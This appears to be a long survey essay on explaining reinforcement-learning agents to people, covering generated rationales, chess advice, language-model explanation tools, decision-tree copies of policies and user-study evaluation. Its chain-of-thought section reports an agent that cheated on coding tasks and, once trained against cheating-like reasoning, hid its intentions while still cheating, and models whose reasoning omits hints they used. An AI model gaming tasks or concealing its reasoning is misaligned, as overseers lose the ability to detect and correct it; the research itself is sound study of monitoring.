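In the first user study, 128 people watched five videos of the frog making a move. Each video came with three sentences: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. Half the participants saw sentences from the small-window version and half from the whole-board version. Everyone rated how confident each sentence made them in the frog's ability, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move, and how much it helped them understand.

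The network's sentences scored significantly higher than the random remarks on all four questions, and lower than the best human explanations. The random remarks were easy to beat, since some mentioned objects that weren't there. The whole-board sentences also scored higher than the small-window ones.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly:

| Question | Preferred small window | Preferred whole board |
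|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

The answers add up to 63, and the paper doesn't account for the other two people. All three preferences were statistically significant. Participants thought the whole-board version planned further ahead. One wrote that knowing the agent's plan "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". Another expected to find the faulty step in the robot's reasoning and fix it.

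The sentences can't support either use, because they don't come from the agent's plan or reasoning. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) says that the small-window version reflects what the agent considers, while the whole-board version can draw on information the agent doesn't consider. For example, an agent that sees only 49 squares can't be waiting for a log on the far side of the screen. The whole-board version, which people preferred, was therefore further from the agent's real decision process. But even the small-window version matches only the agent's view of the board, and its reasons come from human players.

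The moves in the videos also came from human players. The studies show which sentences people like and what those sentences make them believe about an agent, but participants never had to judge whether a sentence was true of the agent that made the move.

### Why plausible reasons might be enough

Ehsan and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to how people explain themselves. People don't always know why they acted as they did and may make up a plausible reason when asked, but others still accept such reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind. The researchers accept that their rationales may not reflect how the agent actually made its decisions, and recommend adding other kinds of explanation where accuracy matters more.

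Such sentences are quick to produce and easy to follow, and they can also create rapport. In the 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine living in a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. Participants watched three robots behave identically in a redrawn version of Frogger, but one gave rationales, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers.

People were significantly more satisfied with the robot that gave rationales than with the other two. One participant said the robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Another complained that it talked too much.

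That is an advantage for a companion in a game but a poor basis for trust. All three robots were equally good at fetching food, so anyone who relied more on the friendly one would have done so only because of how it talked. The sentence network produces the same reason for a given board and move, whether the move came from a skilled agent or from one that picks moves at random. The researchers wondered how inaccurate rationales could become before people lost confidence in the agent, but left the question for later work.

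Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners about the explanation tools they used. One used a program trained on human explanations to explain what a self-driving car did. According to the program, the car had sped up because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The practitioner doubted the agent could reason like this and suspected the car had simply been going downhill.

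The researchers then built a system, LangXRL, that bases its explanations on tests of the agent. As with object saliency maps, it removes one object at a time and measures the effect, here on the probabilities of the agent's actions. It links the strongest influences into a chain and puts the chain into a template, such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian".

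Seven developers and seven users of their agents tried LangXRL and the Georgia Tech method on a driving simulator and on small StarCraft II battles. The researchers had replaced ten of the agent's decisions in each task with bad ones. In the driving task, developers found 87.1% of these with LangXRL and 66.2% with the Georgia Tech method. All participants then took over one of the agent-controlled cars or fighting units and worked alongside the rest:

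| Method used beforehand | Drives completed | StarCraft II battles won |
|---|---|---|
| LangXRL | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| Georgia Tech method | 68.4% | 51.5% |

Eleven of the 14 participants noticed behaviour that contradicted the human-trained explanations. One explanation was that the car had accelerated because the light was green, when the light was red. Yet participants rated these explanations slightly easier to understand than LangXRL's.

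The comparison somewhat supports the view that unfaithful explanations are less useful for working with an agent, but the difference in usefulness could also come from how the explanations were presented. LangXRL let people select moments, see which past observations mattered and edit them, while the Georgia Tech explanations were plain text.

### Chess advice and better play

An explanation can also help someone play better. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested this with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's formulas are handwritten, so an explanation program can use them directly and doesn't need reasons from human players.

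Das and Chernova's program scales the results of the formulas to make them comparable, sorts them by weight and uses prewritten sentences to express the top few. For example, a high score for "passed pawns" can produce advice about a pawn that can advance safely to the other side. If a player proposes a move that ranks in the worst third of those available, the program explains why it is bad.

The formulas don't include checkmate, which ends the game. So Das and Chernova made a second version that also points out captures, checks and upcoming checkmates, and ranks them above Stockfish's own factors.

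The study had 60 participants who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts. On each of three consecutive days, they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. The games were endgames against Stockfish, with at most 12 pieces and a possible win in fewer than five moves. One group never got help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The other two groups saw the highlighted move with a sentence explaining it. One group's sentences came from Stockfish's formulas alone, and the other's came from the version with the additions.

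The study counted only the games people played without help, so it measured what they had learned. The group that read the expanded sentences won significantly more than the group without help and the group that saw only highlighted moves. The group that read sentences based on Stockfish's formulas alone did not do significantly better than either of those groups. The two groups that read sentences didn't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the additions helped.

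If they did, part of the most useful advice was missing from Stockfish's formulas. A reminder to look for checkmate probably helps a beginner a great deal in a short endgame. For teaching, adding what the learner needs may therefore be better than reproducing the program's calculation exactly.

Participants' own sense of whether they had improved was less reliable. Those who read the expanded sentences were significantly more likely to think they had improved than those given no sentences, even on the first day, when the groups' results didn't yet differ significantly.

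### Language models that choose the tool

The Georgia Tech network could explain only Frogger, and templates limit what users can ask. Large language models, which can handle questions in ordinary language, have made both limits easier to avoid. *TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (September 2025), described a system in which several language models run existing explanation methods and put the results into words.

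The test agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it must keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. When an operator types a question, one language model chooses a method that can answer it and supplies the details the method needs, such as the time in question. The methods include calculating how much each measurement contributed to an action, simulating future rewards, broken down by type and time, and simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Another language model then writes the answer using the resulting graphs and a description of the tanks.

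One answer was that each of the two pumps responded mainly to the error in the other pump's tank. This could be important information for an operator who expected each pump to control its own tank.

The system also handles vague requests, such as "why don't we get a more conservative behavior?". It translates the adjective into a number α and recalculates the pump voltages with

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

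Suppose the voltage was 2 and the agent now selects 4. With α = 0.3, the new voltage is 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6, so the pump voltage changes more gradually. The system simulates this behaviour and compares the results with the agent's. If the operator asks about an entirely different control strategy, one language model writes code for it, a second checks that the code does what the operator asked, and a third suggests corrections when something goes wrong.

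To measure accuracy, the researchers wrote 90 questions and checked whether the system picked the right method. With a few examples in its instructions, the best model did so 97.5% of the time, and the smallest model 88.7%. These figures don't measure how often the final answer is correct. The chosen method may not be faithful to the agent, or the language model may misread a graph. The researchers also instructed the model to relate the result to how the tanks work, so it could add a plausible cause that the agent never used. Kim and colleagues assessed the written answers themselves, using examples, and testing them on operators was not one of their research questions.

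### Descriptions that can be checked

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, January 2026), the language model only turns a user's question, such as "when will you tilt the antenna up?", into a database query. The query retrieves the matching moments from recordings of the agent. Another program sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "medium", groups similar situations, and keeps the frequent ones. A template then states the conditions under which the agent takes the action. The researchers had tried letting language models write these summaries, but the models left out some information.

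The researchers test the text by turning it back into rules. If a condition in the text applies, the rules give the action that the agent took most often under that condition. If no condition applies, they use the closest one. The researchers then compare these actions with the agent's recorded actions and run the rules on the task in place of the agent.

In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the best set of rules matched 93.7% of the agent's actions and could complete the task. Rules for balancing a pole on a cart matched about 73% on average when each measurement had two levels, and failed at the task. Rules for landing a spacecraft matched about 41% and also failed. A few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin an attempt, so even a description that is right most of the time may leave out what keeps the agent from failing. The researchers tested the rules on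 the same recordings they had used to write them, so the match would probably be worse in new situations.

Good results don't prove that a description is faithful, either. For an agent that controls the tilt of mobile phone antennas, rules with six levels per measurement matched 80.2% of its actions and earned an average reward of 0.505 per step. Rules with only "high" and "low" matched 70.4% but earned 0.544, closer to the agent's own 0.554. Choosing between the two by reward would have favored the less accurate description.

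A correct description does not necessarily help people either. The six-level text for the antenna agent had about 20 conditions, many of which combined several measurements. Terra and colleagues acknowledge that long explanations can be tiring, but they did not test theirs on users.

### Agents that write down their reasoning

Some agents are language models and can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before acting. The agent then uses this text as part of its input when it chooses an action. Because the text can affect the action, it has a better chance of being a faithful explanation than the Frogger sentences, which came from a separate network and could not affect the frog's moves.

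These agents can now play games they have never seen before. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that people can solve. When it came out in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

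If the agent writes its own remarks, nobody has to collect them from players for each new game. But the gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the surrounding software can affect an agent's performance. If the software drops an earlier observation, the agent may make a bad move without mentioning that observation in its reasoning, because it no longer has it.

A chain of thought can also omit something the model did use. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering a question differs from playing a game, but the result shows that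 written reasoning can be sensible and still leave out something that changed the answer.

Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught more of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Training an agent to give more acceptable explanations can therefore make them less faithful.

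In September 2026, OpenAI stated that this kind of reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. This gives users less evidence of why the model acted, though it doesn't necessarily make the reasoning false. They can still test a stated reason by changing the game. If an agent writes that it is going left to fetch a key, but goes left just as often when there is no key, the key was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

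## Turning the policy into rules or concepts a person can learn

A person could use a short set of rules for the whole game to predict what the agent will do next, and also to play. Researchers get such rules by training a simpler, readable "surrogate policy", usually a decision tree or a short program, to imitate the network. Other researchers try to teach people the concepts behind an agent's moves, such as control of the centre of the board.

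### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. The result of each test determines which test comes next, until the branch ends in a leaf, which holds an action. Each test and each leaf counts as one node.

The simplest way to make a tree is to let the network play, record each state and the action it chose, and fit the tree to these records. This often fails once the tree plays by itself. If the network always keeps its Pong paddle close to the ball, the records never show the paddle far from it. After a few small mistakes, the tree ends up in that situation with no example of how to recover.

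An algorithm called DAgger therefore lets the tree play as well. For each state the tree reaches, the algorithm looks up what the network would have done there and adds that to the records. It then fits a new tree to all the records and repeats the process with that tree.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger makes decision trees much larger than necessary because it treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad, even in states where any action would do. Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by the gap between the network's highest and lowest Q-values there, the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick scenes.

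Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample of the records, selecting each with probability proportional to its weight. A record with a weight of 15 is 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with a weight of 0.3. The tree therefore uses most of its tests on the important decisions.

For Pong, the tree received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the screen image. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each and produced a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A VIPER tree about a sixth as large, with 127 nodes, scored 20. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes, one test and two actions. VIPER's trees can still be larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

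Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, made trees from agents that land a simulated spacecraft. One path through a tree amounts to this rule:

```
if the vertical velocity is -0.1 or lower
and the angular velocity is 0.02 or lower,
fire the main engine
```

The vertical velocity is negative when the craft is descending, and the angular velocity is how fast it is turning. Most people could remember this rule and see why it makes sense, since the main engine slows the descent.

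The rule is readable because the simulator provides each of these quantities as a separate number. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues had to use 16 features that a network calculates from the screen, and these have no known meaning. One path through that tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The researchers had a language model explain the path in words, but the explanation only restated these conditions without relating them to the ghosts or dots in the game.

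### What the copy loses

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of the average rewards:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
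| Running (a simulated cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree did about as well as the network on the first two tasks but earned much less reward in walking and running. Ringer and Tokic think these tasks need a tree with more leaves. That fits an earlier result by Bastani and colleagues, whose tree for a running cheetah earned 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189. But that tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to learn the policy by reading it.

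The spacecraft tree did better than its network, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training and the simpler copy generalised better. An operator who only wants safe landings could replace the network with the tree, which would then describe the policy in use exactly. But if the network stays in control, the tree is a poor guide to the network's bad landings because the tree itself lands well.

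Researchers therefore also measure fidelity, the share of states in which the copy picks the same action as the network. A copy can score very differently on fidelity and reward, as the written rules for the antenna agent did. For one of the spacecraft agents in *ReShap*, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward. Another copy used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. It agreed with the network in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's reward. Neither copy would be a safe basis for predicting how that agent's landings turn out.

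High fidelity can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with a single leaf matched its choices perfectly. The tree quickly shows a developer that something went wrong in training, but its perfect fidelity does not show how well the method copies a more capable agent.

The type of model used for the copy also matters. Qian and colleagues tried linear regression, which calculates one number from the features and rounds it to the nearest action number. In the landing task, 1 stands for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the average is 2, so the copy fires the main engine. The linear regression copies of all three spacecraft agents crashed so badly that their rewards were negative.

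A copy may have a fault that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a program that checks every possible case found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and the program then proved that it never loses.

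People can make such a repair much more easily in a tree than in a network, but they still needed a checking program to find the fault, even though the tree had only 31 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also aims to make such repairs easier.

### When a tree is too large to read

A decision tree with 1,024 leaves can be easy to use for a single decision. If its branches are equally long, a person can get from the top to any leaf in only ten tests, and those tests give a local explanation of the decision. To know the whole policy, though, they would have to learn all 1,024 leaves.

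Ringer and Tokic shorten trees by pruning them. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. Some rarely used nodes are essential, such as one that prevents a crash, so the method tests the tree after each removal. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing smaller batches.

For the pole on a cart, this reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. For a spacecraft whose engines can fire at any strength, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 89.8% of the network's reward, one with 116 leaves earned 52.4%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. Rewards varied greatly from one landing to the next, so chance may explain some of this irregularity.

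Pruning also makes it less certain that the tree describes the agent. The program accepts a removal as long as the tree still earns enough reward, even if it now plays differently from the network. A user may end up with a short, successful set of rules that the agent doesn't follow.

The number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic note that people may find a larger tree with clear features easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features, and they call for user studies to test this. The paths from the trees for landing a spacecraft and playing Ms. Pac-Man, for example, both have three tests, but only one makes sense to a person.

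### Following the rules by hand

Many researchers avoid the expense of testing people. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimated readability from a program's size and run time, reasoning that a person should find a program with fewer steps easier to work through. This let them compare many policies without human studies, but run time doesn't reflect how much easier "vertical velocity" is for a person to understand than "feature 13". None of their small policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, so some games may have no short surrogate that plays well.

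A few studies have asked people to predict what a policy would do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people received policies for balancing a pole on a cart and worked out which action each would choose in given situations. The policies were a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, and a very simple neural network. The researchers expected the tree and the list to be easier to use than the network, and they report statistically significant results. But three nodes are enough to solve this task, so the study provides little evidence about trees with hundreds of nodes.

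Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a similar task with their Ms. Pac-Man tree. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers also timed each answer. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they tested only one tree and no other kind of explanation, so the study can't show that the tree is better than anything else.

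The materials also have problems. The paper lists values for features 2, 4 and 12 in each question, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first. The printed tree is also shortened to three tests deep, while the reported game scores come from the full tree. People who traced the printed tree correctly would have understood a simpler policy than the one that matched the agent's score.

Even without these problems, the task would mainly have tested whether people can compare numbers. Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could have answered every question correctly. To find out whether participants had learned anything about the agent, the researchers would have had to take the tree away and ask for predictions about new scenes.

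### A Minecraft teammate with visible rules

Someone working alongside an agent has less time to read its rules than someone filling in a questionnaire. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who worked with a computer-controlled partner in the building game Minecraft. The teams were "ad hoc", meaning the partners had not worked together before, so people had to form a mental model of the agent quickly.

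The first experiment showed that explanations can improve situational awareness, meaning a person's understanding of what their partner is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the second, the researchers varied how much of their partner's policy people could see and measured how well the team performed.

The effect depended on the person's expertise. Novices benefited from the greater awareness, but processing the information could also slow them down. Experts did significantly worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that for experts, the burden of paying attention to the explanation outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

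An expert can probably guess much of what a sensible partner will do, and has other work to do. A novice has more to gain from the rules but is also more easily overloaded. This suggests showing people the rules before or between games, when reading them doesn't take time away from playing.

### Linking positions to named concepts

Good players usually think in concepts such as "blocking a win" rather than in thresholds, and these concepts are easy to remember and apply to many positions. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) requires such concepts to come from human knowledge of the game, relate to its goal, and apply to many situations. "King safety" meets this definition, but "knight in A4" does not because it doesn't show how the position helps a player win.

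They tested this on Connect 4, in which players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, and on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The Connect 4 concepts include blocking the opponent's win, controlling the centre and making three in a row. A program could find these by checking the board, and prewritten sentences put them into words, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

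The researchers then trained a pair of networks to match moves with sentences. One network turns the positions before and after a move into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training reduces the error

L = (d − y)²

where d is the distance between the two lists, and y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. If d is 0.2, the error is 0.04 for a matching pair but 0.64 for a mismatched one. Matching pairs therefore move closer together, and mismatched pairs move apart. For a new move, the program picks the sentence with the smallest distance. It picked the right one about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander.

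A sentence is "right" here if it fits the position, regardless of how the agent chose the move, as with the Frogger rationales. The concepts can have some connection to the agent, because Das and colleagues also used them in training, giving agents extra reward for moves that matched one. But an agent rewarded for controlling the centre may still have chosen a particular central move for another reason.

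The user studies tested whether the explanations help people play. Each of 75 Connect 4 novices played three scored games, watched an expert player, and then played three more. The researchers did not tell participants that the expert was a trained agent. Another 105 novices did the same with Lunar Lander. The table shows how much participants' average score per move changed; the two games use different scales.

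| What people saw with the expert's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action in words | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The values of the possible actions | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Concepts, filtered | – | +0.03 |
| Concepts, grouped | – | +0.10 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | – | +0.16 |

In Connect 4, the group given concepts improved significantly more than the groups given no explanation, the action alone or the values. A fifth group, whose concepts were assigned by the experts' rules instead of the networks, improved by a similar amount, 0.26, so the networks' occasional wrong sentences did little harm.

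In Lunar Lander, the same approach failed at first. The agent acts many times a second, and nearly every action came with the same long list of reasons, such as moving towards the centre, slowing down and reducing tilt. Das and colleagues filtered out reasons that weren't urgent, using thresholds they chose by studying the agent's flights. They also grouped repeated actions into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. People improved significantly more with both changes than with plain concepts or no explanation.

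The scoring in Connect 4 favoured the concepts. Players earned 10 points for a win, 5 for blocking one, and 1 for taking the centre or making an open three in a row. People who read that the centre is valuable could score higher by playing there, even if they won no more games. Still, the explanations changed how they played, which clarity ratings alone can't show.

Participants in every group generally believed that they had improved, even in groups whose average score fell, so their own judgements were not a reliable measure of improvement.

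### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A list of human concepts can't include concepts that only an agent has discovered. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They started with the network's activations, whereas Das and colleagues started with a list of named concepts.

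They treated a concept as a direction in the activations, meaning a combination of activations that can be stronger or weaker in a given position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They then calculated a combination of as few activations as possible that was stronger along the chosen line. Such a combination can reflect a plan over several moves, like the plans that other researchers found inside Sokoban agents.

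This method produces many candidate concepts, most of which are useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were strong examples of it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could represent it better than patterns from human games.

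In a study, four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions to such puzzles, and solved new ones. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first, though some improved much more than others. The concepts had no ready-made names, so the players had to work out the common idea from the examples.

This is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a self-taught agent has learned. It is weaker evidence about how well the method works, because only four players took part and some of the gain could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The grandmasters may also have learned a somewhat different idea from the one in the network, and the puzzles could not reveal the difference if both ideas led to the same moves.

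The result may not extend to beginners. A grandmaster can work out the likely replies to an unexpected move, compare the position with thousands of familiar ones and notice what is new, while a beginner would see only a list of moves. The filter for new concepts makes this worse because it removes what chess players already know, which is what a beginner most needs. When Das and Chernova taught beginners with the chess program Stockfish, the beginners improved with much simpler advice, such as looking for checks and captures.

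The method might still work for beginners if researchers kept familiar concepts and chose easier examples. But a weak version of AlphaZero is a doubtful stand-in for a human beginner, because it can train on far more examples than a person would study and doesn't have to put the idea into words.

### Rules that make people play worse

In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. A program should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using rules that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. They disguised the game so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

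The researchers identified two conditions that a rule has to meet, which together they call a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough for a person to learn, given how many other rules they might confuse it with. Applying it must take less mental effort than working out the move without it.

Compared with people who learned by themselves, people who learned with rules inside this window played significantly better, and those who learned with rules outside it played significantly worse. A correct rule can therefore make people play worse, probably because they spend their effort trying to learn or apply it instead of finding a method that suits them.

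In ordinary noughts and crosses, for example, "make two threats at once" is easy to remember and saves a player from checking every reply. A rule that lists each possible reply over the next three moves may be just as correct, but a player might find it quicker to try out the moves in their head. Whether a rule is worth learning also depends on the player. Someone who already spots double threats at a glance would spend time reading the rule and gain nothing from it.

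The Minecraft results fit this account, since the experts may have found it easier to coordinate with their partner by watching it than by reading its policy. The lists of reasons in Lunar Lander may also have been too long to use in the time available. Neither study measured the cognitive window, so these are only possible explanations. The size of a surrogate tree is also not enough to predict whether it will help a player. A 31-node tree might help a novice who would otherwise be guessing but slow down a good player who can already see where the ball is going.

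## Testing whether users understand the agent

A correct rule can make people play worse, and researchers discovered this only by having people play. Most explanation methods are never tested this way. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with human participants. User studies are more common in research on self-learning agents, but most papers still lack them. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers in 2024 and found user studies in 16, according to Towers and colleagues.

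Even researchers who run user studies often just ask people how clear or satisfying an explanation was. Gyevnar and Towers argue that these ratings reflect people's opinions but don't show whether the explanation is useful in practice, and that they can depend on how the researchers word the questions. They call for objective measures, which record what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the agent's next move.

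Xiong and colleagues call a measure "objective" only if it involves no people, so they class even action prediction as subjective. They worry that relying too heavily on human evaluation rewards explanations for being persuasive. This is a serious objection to ratings but a weaker one to predictions, because people who believe a false explanation will often predict the wrong move.

### Predicting the next action

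In an action prediction test, people see a situation and say what the agent will do. Researchers can easily mark the answers by running the policy. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the test with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier, and skeletons threaten a villager. The participant predicts whether the soldier will move in one of four directions or attack. The right answer is north, towards the villager.

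The test can also mislead, because anyone who expects soldiers to protect villagers could answer this example correctly without understanding the agent. A correct answer also reveals little about the agent's strategy, since an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal. People who studied the dragon game predicted over 70% of the agents' actions but could hardly tell which agent was thrifty.

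An explanation used in the test also can't mention the agent's next action, even if that is what a user most needs to know, because it would give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers suggest a variation in which people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently, such as moving the villager three squares closer to the soldier. The answer is harder to guess, but a counterfactual explanation would still give it away.

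### Recognising a goal or an agent

In a goal identification test, researchers train several agents on the same game with different rewards. They then show people one agent's decision, with an explanation, and ask which reward the agent was trained to pursue. This tests whether people understand the agent's behaviour beyond its next move, but it takes more work to set up.

The researchers know which reward they used, but an agent may have learned to pursue something else. If they had used the CoinRun agent in such a test, they would have marked "get the coin" as correct and "go right" as wrong, although "go right" describes its behaviour better. Before using an agent in a test, they should check that it still pursues its reward when the game changes.

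Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Sub-goals may be more useful to someone investigating a fault, but the reward doesn't determine them, so researchers would have to decide on the right answers by hand.

Other tests ask people to judge several agents or tell them apart, which resembles choosing which version to use in practice. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava, then assessed updated versions of its policy. The researchers showed participants how the game is scored. Otherwise they might have misjudged the scoring, as people may have done with the Pac-Man agent that survived longest.

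A test like this is too easy if the agents differ too much. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read a summary of an agent and picked the matching video from three, which showed a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. Most people could probably recognise the random agent from a summary that conveyed little except that it wandered about. Agents with similar skill but different priorities would make a harder test.

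### Finding the cause of a failure

An operator often needs to know why an agent failed. To test whether users can work this out, researchers usually create the fault themselves, as they did when they rearranged the coffee-making agent's kitchen, because otherwise they might not know the right answer. But participants then know there is a fault to find, while an operator may first have to notice it. The explanation may also simply show participants the fault.

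Boggess and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a robot team's failure. Participants saw a map on which the team had failed at a task, with an explanation of which conditions it hadn't met. They then had to predict the robots' behaviour on a second map, which would have been difficult for someone who had only memorised the first failure. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline that left out how the robots depended on each other, and they took no longer.

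### Playing alongside the agent

If an explanation is meant to help people work with an agent, researchers can measure how well the two work together. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver onion soup. One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. A program announced the agent's current subtask at certain moments, such as when the human was in the way.

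Of the 38 participants, 14 got no announcements, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them spoken. Each person played four rounds. The average score was 125 points without announcements and 114 with them. Scores rose by 4.6 points per round without announcements and 9.3 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Fernandes and Sardinha think the faster improvement may mean that explanations help people adapt to the agent. But if scores rose in a straight line, these averages and slopes put people without announcements at about 118 points at the start and 132 at the end, and people with announcements at about 100 and 128. The people with announcements may have improved faster only because they started with lower scores, possibly because the announcements distracted them at first.

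People who heard the announcements felt a clearly weaker bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who read the announcements and 4.7 for people who got none. The agent could choose a new subtask at every step, so an announcement could become wrong a moment after it appeared. A participant who read the announcements complained that the agent said it "was going to do A and then did B or C".

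Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that a voice makes people expect a partner that keeps its word. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, so they may also have missed the broken promises. A test with an agent that does what it announces could show whether people object to the voice itself.

The score is a useful measure of team performance but a poor measure of understanding. These participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and a skilled player can often do well with a partner they don't understand. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also counting conflicts, such as partners blocking each other or starting the same job. In a kitchen, these counts would show more directly whether people anticipate where the agent is going.

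### Asking people whether they understand

Asking people whether they understand or trust an agent is easier than testing them. Their answers can show which explanations they are willing to use, but several studies suggest that the answers don't reliably show what people have learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an expert agent explained decisions about Social Security to people who knew little about the subject. Their satisfaction with the explanations was only weakly related to their test results. They were satisfied even with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but don't help people do anything.

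In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people did significantly better with explanations they could act on than with placebo explanations or none at all. A survey of their opinions alone would not have shown this, because they rated all three about equally and were slightly more satisfied with the agent that explained nothing.

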